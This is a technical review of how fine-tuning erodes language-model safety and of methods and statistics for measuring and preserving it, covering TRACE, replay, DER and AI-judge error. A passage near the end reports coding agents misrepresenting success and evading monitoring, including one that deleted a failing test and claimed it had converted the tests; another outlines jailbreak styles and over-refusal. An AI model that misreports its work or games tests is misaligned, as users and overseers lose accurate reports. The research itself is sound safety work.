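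A tie is also hard to interpret. It means that GPT-4 rated the two answers as equally harmful, but the trained model's answer may be harmless only because the model can no longer answer anything well, which is a real possibility given how much instruction following declined. An experimenter can check this by adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a request to explain why a slur is offensive, and seeing whether the model still answers them properly.

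*Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown of Llama-2-7B-Chat's results on TRACE's safety test. The paper's method limits training to the directions in each weight matrix that seem to matter least to earlier abilities.

| Method | Trained model less harmful | Tie | Trained model more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| LoRA | 0% | 86% | 14% |
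| Replay | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Nayak and colleagues' method | 18% | 78% | 4% |

Most verdicts in every row are ties, but in the first three rows all the others are losses for the trained model. If training had not affected safety, a verdict that was not a tie would be equally likely to favour either model. Replay lost on 12% of the 178 prompts, or about 21, and won on none. The chance of that would be (1/2)²¹, or about one in two million. Full fine-tuning lost on only 2%, or three or four prompts, which could easily be chance. So the table supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion for full fine-tuning but not for LoRA or replay.

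Oddly, replay did worse here than full fine-tuning, although it was the best method for retaining tasks. LIMA might have had the same effect as Alpaca, by training the model to answer general questions in full, but neither paper tests this. The percentages also don't show how often any model produced hateful speech, because GPT-4 could have preferred one polite refusal to another for its tone.

### What 178 prompts can rule out

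Suppose the trained model had answered all 178 prompts safely, the best possible result. Its true rate of harmful answers, p, could still be above zero. If the prompts are independent draws from the requests that matter, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

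p ≈ 3/n

For 178 prompts the limit is 1.7%. A chatbot that answered about 170 of every 10,000 such requests harmfully would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score on the 178 prompts. The shortcut gives a limit that is a little too high when n is small. For ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives the 26% quoted earlier for a method that succeeds on all ten streams.

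Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 prompts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. Sampling ten answers to each of 300 prompts can't replace testing 3,000 different prompts, because the extra answers add little information about requests outside the set. Any failures raise the limit, and four harmful answers out of 178 would put it at about 5%.

A small test is even worse at detecting change. If training raised the rate of harmful answers fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, the expected number among 178 answers would rise from about 0.5 to 2.7, and there would still be a 7% chance of seeing none after training.

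The bound also applies only to requests like those in the sample. CoNa's prompts were chosen deliberately, so even a perfect score would not show that a model answers at most 1.7% of real users' hateful requests harmfully, let alone requests for malware.

### How papers of 2025 and 2026 use TRACE

Most later work uses TRACE to compare ways of preventing forgetting and measures success by task scores. *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) does this with all eight tasks. Zhang and colleagues likewise judge their method by average task score and backward transfer. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) and *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) also check general abilities. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses newer Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters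 and focuses on preserving instruction following.

Nayak and colleagues are unusual in reporting safety, but they report win rates instead of a Safety Delta. In their abstract, they present the method as maintaining both general abilities and safety, but the model's maths score still fell from 26.1% to 7.7%.

Some papers run only part of the stream. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) uses six tasks with 3,000 examples each and scores all of them by ROUGE-L, including those that TRACE scores by accuracy. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, use three tasks with 500 examples each on models of about a billion parameters. They describe TRACE's three deltas but instead measure the KL divergence between each checkpoint's next-token predictions and the starting model's on a fixed set of prompts. One of the arithmetic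 tasks consistently caused the largest increase in divergence. This kind of measure can detect that an update has changed a model's general behaviour, but not whether the change affected refusals.

Results are hard to compare even between papers that run all eight tasks. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 34.3 for plain LoRA training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 12.7 in the original TRACE results. That gap of nearly 22 points is much larger than the 2.3 points by which their own method beats its closest competitor. They warn that published baselines use different settings and that the competitor trained for only one pass per task.

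Copying old results can introduce errors too. For full fine-tuning, Nayak and colleagues list an average score of 23.0 with backward transfer of −8.3. In the original paper, 23.0 comes from a run with 500 examples per task and −8.3 from a run with 5,000. They also list backward transfer of +6.2 for O-LoRA, a LoRA method designed to reduce interference between tasks. The original table gives 6.2% without a sign, but it also omits the minus sign from known losses, so O-LoRA's figure is probably a loss. For an experimenter who needs a baseline, rerunning it is safer than copying the published figures.

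Researchers now mostly leave safety out when they describe TRACE. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey from August, lists the benchmark's measures as task performance, forgetting, general ability and instruction following. The survey also covers four other benchmarks that train models on a sequence of tasks: CITB, CoIN, MLLM-CL and MLLM-CTBench. It lists no safety measure for any of them, so none is a ready-made successor for testing whether models stay safe as they learn.

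For now, the practical option is to run TRACE's stream and add safety tests to it. Testing the starting model and all eight later checkpoints on 3,000 varied harmful prompts would take 27,000 answers per run. Scoring each answer separately, instead of comparing pairs, would give the absolute rates that a Safety Delta needs.

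## Comparing training methods meant to preserve safety

Six studies since 2024 have tested ways of keeping a model safe during fine-tuning. They used open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and most measured safety by attack success rate. Their results can't be combined into a single ranking because the studies started with models at very different levels of safety and gave safety data to some methods but not others. Three of the studies also tested only one round of later training.

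### Task order in 2024

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model forgets safety training more than other training. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a capability task, one after the other, in both orders. Every dataset had 2,261 examples, so dataset size could not explain the outcome. The capability tasks were science and common-sense questions. The safety tasks were labelling statements about minority groups as toxic or not, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark.

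In all nine pairings of a safety task with a capability task, the model forgot more when the safety task came first. On average, safety accuracy fell by 17.9 points after capability training, while capability accuracy fell by 3.8 points after safety training. Revisiting 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, nearly restored the original scores. On the toxicity task, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims, whichever capability task came second.

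Confusion about answer formats probably caused some of this, as with TRACE's central bank task. Toxicity labeling scores fell most, by 38 points, after training on yes-or-no questions, which also offer two options. None of the three safety tasks tested whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### Replay, weight penalties and merging

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared six methods of protecting a model's refusals during later training. They safety-trained the base version of Llama 2 7B themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that sound harmful. They then trained a LoRA adapter on maths problems, film-review sentiment or Python programming. Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, scored the answers to three sets of harmful requests.

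The method they favour is Dark Experience Replay (DER). Where ordinary replay stores only old requests and their answers, DER also stores the logits that the safety-trained model produced for those answers. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Training then minimises

new-task error + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where z stands for the stored logits, f(x) for the current model's logits on the same example, and λ for the strength of the penalty.

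Suppose the answer to a request for malware could begin with only two words, "Sorry" or "Sure". The safety-trained model gives "Sorry" a logit of 5 and "Sure" a logit of 1, so the chance of "Sorry" is 98%. After some training on maths, the logits are 3 and 4, which lowers the chance to 27%. The penalty is the sum of the squared changes, (3 − 5)² + (4 − 1)² = 13, and training reduces it by moving both logits back towards their old values. Alssum and colleagues stored 250 safety examples for maths and sentiment and 500 for programming, or 5% of the task data.

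Two other methods store safety examples. A-GEM removes the part of an update that would raise the error on those examples, and Refresh Learning adds a brief unlearning step before each replay step. The remaining three methods store none. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal activations on the new data close to their old values. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), described earlier, penalizes changes to important weights. MagMax merges the models saved after each stage. For each weight, it keeps the value furthest from the base model's.

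Each cell gives the attack success rate after training on clean data, with the score on the new task in brackets. Both are percentages.

| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 (24.8) | 6.2 (95.4) | 46.4 (20.7) |
| DER | 0.5 (22.0) | 0.7 (94.4) | 0.5 (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9 (22.6) | 1.6 (95.4) | 0.4 (20.7) |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 (22.0) | 0.2 (87.3) | 0.0 (20.1) |
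| LwF | 2.7 (20.4) | 2.1 (94.5) | 4.3 (18.9) |
| MagMax | 16.0 (22.8) | 2.2 (90.4) | 9.3 (14.6) |
| EWC | 44.8 (23.8) | 1.6 (92.2) | 8.7 (8.5) |

On clean data, A-GEM did about as well as DER, but it did worse when 10% of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. On this poisoned data, attack success rates were 1.7% to 5.9% with DER, 6.8% to 16.6% with A-GEM, and above 76% with plain fine-tuning. Lisa, an existing defence that also uses safety data, had a lower attack success rate than DER on two of the three poisoned tasks. The case for DER is therefore that it better balances safety and task performance. For example, the small Gemma-2B model had a lower attack success rate with Lisa than with DER (0.6% against 4.0%), but solved only 21.0% of the maths problems, against 32.6% with DER.

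For all three tasks, LwF's attack success rates are identical to the decimal on poisoned and clean data, which looks like a copying error. Its attack success rate was 55.6% when harmful examples made up 20% of the maths data, so its low figures at 10% are not very reliable.

After training with DER, the model also refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with about 1% after plain fine-tuning. Each run consisted of safety training followed by a single task, so the study did not test whether DER keeps a model safe over a long series of tasks.

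### Replay over three successive tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, built on DER, using three of TRACE's tasks (Python, German news and ScienceQA). They trained LoRA adapters on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They mixed the same 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 examples. Of these 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. They tested replaying the recorded answers, matching logits as DER does, and doing both together.

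The table gives percentages after training on all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. Attack success is measured on 240 requests in the HarmBench test set, and over-refusal on 500 harmless requests chosen to sound harmful.

| Method | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
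| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Replay of answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| DER | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

DER kept each model close to its original behavior. This was enough for Llama, which already refused almost every harmful request, but Mistral had complied with half of them and continued to do so. Replaying the answers taught Mistral to refuse harmful requests, but it also refused two-thirds of the harmless ones. A larger share of harmless examples helped a little. A 50:50 mixture reduced over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

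The methods learned the new tasks about equally well. For example, Mistral's final Python score was between 53.2 and 54.1 for all four, so a failure to learn cannot explain the difference in safety. With both kinds of replay together, attack success ended below its starting level for both models in all six possible task orders. This is good evidence that better protection during training can prevent the safety losses seen with plain fine-tuning. However, the experiment covers only three updates, and the replayed requests resemble those in the test. The results don't show what happens to safety behaviour that is not replayed.

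Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, plain fine-tuning and replay of answers rotated this direction by about the same amount, but attack success was 69.6% after plain fine-tuning and 1.0% after replay. Experimenters therefore can't rank methods by how well they preserve the refusal direction.

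*SafeAnchor* (2026) also covers three successive domains, and combines limits on weight changes with replay that starts when needed. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, plain LoRA training lowered a safety score from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6, with each drop larger than the last. With the new method, the final score was 85.2, and performance on the new domains was within 1.3 points of plain training. Safety losses do not always grow with each task. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's plain runs on Mistral, attack success fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task.

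### Leaving out the examples that push hardest

All the replay methods need a stock of safety data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, do without it by choosing which of the new examples to train on. They measure each example's gradient, whose size shows how strongly training on that example alone would push the weights. For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

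1. Compute the model's error on every example.
2. Drop the examples whose error is more than one standard deviation from the batch average. About 68% remain.
3. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example, and find the median.
4. Train only on the examples closest to that median, up to 20% of the original batch.

With a batch of 32, about 22 examples would survive the second step and the model would train on six.

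The examples with the largest gradients tend to have very short answers. In Dolly, the set of everyday instructions that Qi and colleagues also used, these answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with gradients near the median. An aligned model tends to write long answers, so training it on a one-word answer requires a large change. To test whether such examples do more damage to safety, Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three subsets of Dolly, each with 3,000 examples. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, 12.7% with a random subset and 5.8% with moderate gradients. They attribute the damage to elasticity, a model's tendency to return to its pre-training behaviour.

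The main experiment trained three models on four tasks in a row: Dolly, maths problems, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The safety test was AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The attack success rates are averages over the checkpoints after each task and over three runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Plain | Random selection | EWC | O-LoRA | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
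| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 40.2% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 14.1% | 6.8% | 6.0% |

Random selection is a useful control because training on fewer examples gives a model less opportunity to change. On Qwen3-4B, random selection accounts for 4.8 of the 10.6 points by which the new method beats plain training, and the choice of examples accounts for the other 5.8.

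The weight penalty EWC gave Llama-3.1-8B a slightly lower attack success rate than plain training, 40.2% against 44.2%, and it was also safer on the other two models. The paper's statement that EWC "notably worsens safety" on Llama contradicts these results. EWC did look worse on HarmBench, at 31.0% against 27.8%, but the standard deviations of 6.7 and 3.7 points make that gap unconvincing. The results support only the weaker conclusion that EWC protected Llama poorly.

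Gradient selection also taught some tasks less well than plain training. Immediately after the maths training, Qwen3-4B solved 69.9% of the test problems with gradient selection and 76.6% with plain training. Training on the medical questions raised its score by 0.4 points with gradient selection and 3.9 with plain training. O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks in separate directions, matched or nearly matched plain training on both tasks, and its attack success rate was 6.8%. For Qwen3-4B, there is therefore little evidence that gradient selection is safer than O-LoRA. The model did retain more of its maths ability with gradient selection, scoring 61.8% at the end of the task sequence, compared with 52.9% with O-LoRA.

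### Natural refusals, and two ways to rank them

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) changed the original safety training instead of the later updates. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that". Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the harmful requests they tested began with "I cannot provide information". They suspected that a model learns such a sentence as an isolated habit, which later training easily overwrites. So they had another model explain what was wrong with each request and respond accordingly, then trained on those answers.

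Each base model was trained on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with either stock or natural refusals. It then had one plain update on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. A language model rated the harmfulness of the trained model's answers to AdvBench from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. Qi and colleagues counted only scores of 5.

The Qwen2.5-7B results show why the choice of comparison matters. The third row is for a variant that trains the model to switch to a stock refusal after a harmful beginning.

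| Safety answers | Harmful before the update | Harmful after | Rise | Share of safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 points | 50% |
| Natural refusals | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 points | 58% |
| Stock refusals after a harmful beginning | 64.8% | 76.4% | 11.6 points | 67% |

The model with natural refusals ended 16 points safer than the one with stock refusals, although its harmful rate rose by 4.3 points more. Natural refusals are the better choice for deployment, because users are exposed to the final harmful rate. It is unclear which behaviour is more durable. The model with natural refusals lost more points of safety but kept a larger share of the safe answers it started with. The difference between the two rises is also not much larger than the combined seed-to-seed variation in the four rates, which is about 3.3 points.

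Ranking the variants by the rise in harmful responses alone would favour the one in the third row, which ended as the most harmful of the three. If a model already answers 65% of requests harmfully, its harmful rate can rise by at most 35 percentage points. Measuring the loss as a share of initial safety would favour the same variant, because it also kept the largest share. A better test of durability would adjust the safety training until the models start at the same harmful rate, then give them the same update. Where that isn't possible, the report should give the starting and final rates as well as the difference.

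On the other two models, natural refusals led to fewer harmful answers than stock refusals both before and after the later update. On Mistral 7B, harmful answers rose from 23.9% to 86.5% with stock refusals and from 10.5% to 70.1% with natural ones. On Llama 3 8B, they rose from 41.9% to 79.8% and from 35.1% to 60.6%. Natural refusals also lasted better on Llama when the later update was on maths. But even the best of these models gave harmful answers to more than half the requests after one harmless update, so models trained on natural refusals still need protection during later training.

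The method that produces the safest model at release may not produce the safest model after an update. In a separate experiment on an Alpaca model, Zhang and colleagues compared rules for choosing among safe answers. Random choice gave the lowest harmful rate at first, 11.9%, but the rate rose to 61.0% after the update. Choosing the answers that were most probable under the original model gave 14.8% at first and 58.6% afterwards.

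It is less clear why natural refusals last longer. They average 117 words in the Llama data, so 1,000 of them contain far more safety text than 1,000 stock refusals, and the study does not separate the effects of length, variety and relevance to the request. The result may be linked to the work on gradients, since stock refusals produced a gradient about eight times as large as natural ones in the model's output layer. An arbitrary fixed sentence produced a gradient of nearly the same size. Like Dolly's one-word answers, a stock refusal is short and doesn't fit how the model normally writes.

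### The studies side by side

"Updates" is the number of training rounds after safety training. Unless otherwise noted in the table, results compare plain fine-tuning with the protected model at the end of the run.

| Study | Models | Later training data | Updates | Safety test | Method and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ung and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Science or common-sense questions | 1 | Accuracy on toxicity, bias and dialogue tasks | Average loss of 17.9 points; revisiting 5% of the safety data nearly restores it |
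| Alssum and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2B | Maths, sentiment or programming | 1 | Three sets of harmful requests | DER: attack success 66.0% → 0.5% (Llama, clean maths data) |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Python, German news, science questions | 3 | HarmBench, plus harmless requests | Replay with DER: attack success 68.7% → 7.4% (Mistral) and 33.5% → 1.1% (Llama), over six orders |
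| *SafeAnchor* | Llama 2 7B Chat | Three domains | 3 | Safety score, higher is better | Limits on weight changes with replay: 43.6 → 85.2 |
| Bach and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B | Instructions, maths, medicine, reading | 4 | AdvBench, HarmBench | Moderate gradients: attack success 16.6% → 6.0% (Qwen3-4B, average over checkpoints) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 1 | AdvBench | Natural instead of stock refusals: harmful answers 74.8% → 58.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) |

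### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Comparing the safety of models trained with different methods is fair only if they have learned the new task equally well. In the programming experiment by Alssum and colleagues, attack success was 8.7% with EWC and 46.4% with plain training, but the EWC model solved only 8.5% of the programming problems, against 20.7% with plain training. Learning rate can also distort the comparison. Ung and colleagues found that a lower learning rate on the second task reduced forgetting of the first, so a method can easily look better just because it was run at a lower rate. An experimenter should therefore run each method at several learning rates, record the score on each task straight after the model trains on it, and compare safety where those scores are equal.

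A fair comparison also has to control for the number of trainable weights. A rank-16 adapter has twice as many as a rank-8 adapter, so a method given the smaller one may do less damage simply because it can change the model less. The rank of the combined change over the whole task stream matters too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado train a new rank-16 adapter for each task and merge it into the model, so after three tasks the combined change can have a rank of up to 48, compared with at most 16 for a method that keeps retraining a single rank-16 adapter.

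Adding replayed examples also lengthens training. In the same study, the replay runs took 1,032 steps per task, compared with 936 for the original plain runs. To check whether the extra steps mattered, the researchers repeated plain training with the replay runs' batches and number of steps, but ignored the error on the replayed examples. Average attack success changed by at most 3.3 points, far less than the effect of replay. Other studies could copy this control, which is easy to run.

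Safety data is harder to equalise, because some methods don't use any. At a minimum, the comparison should include a baseline that simply mixes the same safety examples into the new training data. Otherwise, a method may look better only because it had safety examples to train on.

A fair comparison also requires tuning each method. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried SafeLoRA, which edits an adapter after training to keep its changes in line with the original safety training. For Mistral in one task order, the attack success rate was 77.5% at one threshold, no better than without SafeLoRA, but 50.4% at a stricter threshold, slightly below the starting model's rate. Testing only the first threshold would have made SafeLoRA look ineffective.

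Task order can matter more than the random seed. In the same plain runs, the standard deviation of final attack success across three seeds was 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama, compared with 7.4 and 12.2 across the six orders. When the science questions came first, they raised Llama's attack success only from 5.8% to 10.4%, but when they came last, final attack success averaged 47.7%. An experimenter limited to a few runs should use most of them to test different orders and the rest to repeat an order with different seeds, to measure the remaining noise.

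Researchers also need to choose task orders carefully. Two of the three orders in the full comparison of methods ended with the science questions, so plain training on Llama averaged 38.3% over those three orders, compared with 33.5% over all six. A balanced set puts each task in each position once. Three of the six orders form such a set, and Llama averages 31.9% over them. TRACE's eight tasks have 40,320 possible orders, but a balanced set needs only eight runs.

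Every method should be tested on the same task orders, because changing the order can reverse how the methods rank. When Bach and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two new task orders, EWC had an attack success rate of 15.5% in one, compared with 7.8% for random selection, and 12.8% in the other, compared with 15.5% for random selection.

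## Choosing what to measure after each update

Most studies of protective methods counted how often a model complied with direct requests for harm. That count would miss many of the ways the pharmacy chain's chatbot could fail. After an update, the bot might refuse every direct request for a lethal dose but reveal it to a customer who claims to be a nurse. It might also refuse to answer a parent who asks about paracetamol for a toddler, or report that it has cancelled an order when it hasn't.

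### Five kinds of behaviour

Compliance with direct harmful requests is easy to measure and compare across checkpoints, but it is a coarse measure. SORRY-Bench, a common set of such requests, has 440 prompts on 44 topics, and ten prompts per topic are too few to show much about any one topic.

Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, can expose weakened refusals earlier than direct requests can. They disguise the request as fiction, write it in code, or add a string of characters found by automated search. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Over 50 attempts, a rise in p from 2% to 4% raises that chance from 64% to 87%. A fixed list of jailbreaks can make an updated model look safer than it is, because a string tuned to the released model may stop working after any change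 to the weights. A fairer test repeats the search against each checkpoint with the same budget.

Refusing harmless requests is the opposite error, and its rate should be read alongside the rate of compliance with harmful ones. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An AI judge flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers to harmful prompts and 17.9% of the trained model's. Refusals of harmless English prompts fell from 9.6% to between 6% and 7%. Adding five copies of 47 of the original model's refusals to the training data lowered the share of flagged Korean answers to between 6% and 9%, but the model then refused 13% to 15% of the harmless English prompts. A model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones only if one rate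 falls and the other doesn't rise. When one falls and the other rises, as in these results, the model may only have become more or less willing to refuse in general.

Truthfulness tests such as TruthfulQA use questions about which many people hold false beliefs. A lower score after an update could mean that the model has forgotten the facts, or that it has become more likely to tell users what they want to hear. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter can ask each question neutrally, then ask it again in a context that gives the model a reason to lie, such as a conversation with a customer who hopes to hear that a supplement works. A false answer that contradicts the neutral one is a sign of dishonesty.

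Misconduct in tasks with tools takes the most work to score, because the evidence is in the model's actions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then told the user that it had converted the tests. A judge that read only the final message would have missed the deletion.

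### When lost ability looks like safety

A model that can no longer write a working program can't write working malware. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 harmless instructions. They translated the instructions so that they could train each model separately in nine languages. After the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained in Hindi, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 42.3% to 4.8% in Hindi and from 83.2% to 36.5% in English.

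The model had also begun to comply with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the large apparent gain in safety came from the model collapsing. Two common checks of ability did not reveal a problem. The model's predictions of ordinary English text had not worsened, and its scores on a short multiple-choice exam generally held steady. When they trained models for five passes through the data instead of one, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, which they also attribute to collapse.

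The harmless look-alike requests suggested earlier for TRACE can expose such a collapse if they require the same skills as the harmful ones. For example, a request for a file-backup script could be paired with a request for ransomware. Suppose that after an update, compliance with harmful requests falls from 10% to 6%, while the share of matched harmless requests the model answers competently falls from 80% to 40%. If the model is equally able to answer both sets, its compliance with the harmful requests it can answer has risen from 12.5% (10/80) to 15% (6/40). The judge should also sort answers into refusals, usable harmful answers and incoherent text, because a judge that chooses only between "safe" and "unsafe" counts incoherent text as safe.

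### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 harmful prompts before and after an update. The model now answers 40 that it used to refuse, and refuses 38 that it used to answer. The attack success rate has risen by 0.2 percentage points, although the model's behaviour has changed on 78 prompts. If the 40 newly answered prompts are about overdoses and the 38 newly refused ones are about offensive jokes, the update has made the model more dangerous.

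Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) make the same point about knowledge in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. Remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They count losses (items the model got right before training and wrong after) separately from gains (items it got wrong before and right after). A safety test can likewise count responses that went from safe to unsafe separately from those that went from unsafe to safe.

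Some of these changes are chance. On a multiple-choice test with k options, a model may guess correctly before training and wrongly afterwards without having forgotten anything. If accuracy is a before training and b after, the expected share of such false losses is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the correction is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%. The paper's worked example subtracts about 4 points, which does not match the formula. The correction suits multiple-choice truthfulness tests. Refusals involve no guessing between options, but a model that samples its words at random may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. An experimenter can measure this variation by running the released model twice. If the two runs differ on 70 of 1,000 prompts, sampling could account for most of the 78 changes after the update, whereas a difference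 on only 10 would mean the update has changed a good deal.

McNemar's test checks for a net rise in unsafe responses by treating each prompt whose result changed as a fair coin toss, like the verdicts that were not ties in TRACE's safety test. If 12 prompts turn unsafe and 3 turn safe, the probability of fair tosses giving a split at least that uneven is 3.5%. A split of 40 to 38 gives no evidence of a net rise, so the experimenter has to read the prompts that changed.

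### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a rise in harmful answers from p₁ = 2% to p₂ = 4%. The usual formula for the number of prompts per checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts.

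This assumes independent samples. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints usually reduces the number needed, because most prompts give the same outcome both times. If responses change from safe to unsafe on 2.5% of prompts and from unsafe to safe on 0.5%, about 590 prompts are enough. Near-duplicate prompts increase the number needed. When each request appears in m wordings whose outcomes have correlation ρ, n prompts carry about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ten wordings of each of 114 requests and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,140 prompts carry only about as much information as 207 independent ones.

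A company that tests every week at the 5% level should expect one or two false reports of a rise in harmful answers each year, even if nothing changes. It could also miss a slow rise. A test of this size would rarely detect an increase of 0.2 percentage points from one week to the next, but that adds up to ten points in a year. The company should therefore compare each checkpoint with the reference model as well as with the previous checkpoint. How large a rise should block a release is a separate decision.

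### Errors by AI judges

Tests of this size usually rely on an AI judge. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the judge catches a share s of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe answers, the measured rate is

sp + f(1 − p)

If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 3% of safe answers, the measured rate of harmful answers is 4.7%. Checkpoints can still be compared if the judge makes the same errors at each one. But if an update changes only the model's style, and the judge then wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, the measured rate rises to 6.7% even though the model is no more harmful.

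Nikkumbh and colleagues found signs of this problem. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read a sample of answers from one run without knowing which model had written them. Harmful answers rose by 14.1 percentage points according to the judge's verdicts, but by 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points according to the three readers'. One of the paper's authors also read answers and detected no rise. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the judge flagged rose by 5.5 points after training. If that increase is entirely due to the judge's reaction to the new style, the average rise in harmful answers over three runs shrinks from 12.7 to 7.2 points. On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the judge's verdicts showed a rise of 21 points, but only two of four readers detected any.

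The researchers had checked this judge against human labels beforehand. It agreed on 24 of 30 Korean answers, exactly the 80% they required, and three other judges failed the check. A judge can therefore pass a reasonable check and still exaggerate the difference between two checkpoints.

An experimenter can reduce the risk by scoring harmless prompts with the same judge and having people read a blinded sample of answers from both checkpoints. The readers should spend much of their time on prompts where the judge's verdict changed. For one reader, the verdict had changed on 53 of 225 prompts, and those 53 accounted for 16 of the 17 extra harmful answers. Readers still need to check some of the other prompts to find harm that the judge missed both times. If the developer replaces the judge partway through a trajectory, the new judge has to rescore the old answers too.

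### How near a collapse lies

Two checkpoints may both refuse 99% of harmful requests, yet one may be much closer to losing its refusals. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, proposed a score called VISAGE to measure this. They randomly changed the weights of safety-trained models and found what they call a safety basin. Small changes left refusals nearly intact, but beyond a certain size they abruptly collapsed.

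To calculate the score, the experimenter picks a random direction d in the space of weights, scaled to the size of the model's own weights θ. The next step is to set the weights to θ + αd for many values of α on either side of zero and measure the attack success rate S(α) at each. After repeating this for several directions, the experimenter computes

VISAGE = average of [100% − S(α)], over points where S(α) is below 100%

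If attack success at four such points is 0%, 0%, 10% and 60%, the score is 82.5. A higher score means the model stays safer as its weights change. The average leaves out points of total collapse, so the size of the change that caused a collapse is worth reporting separately.

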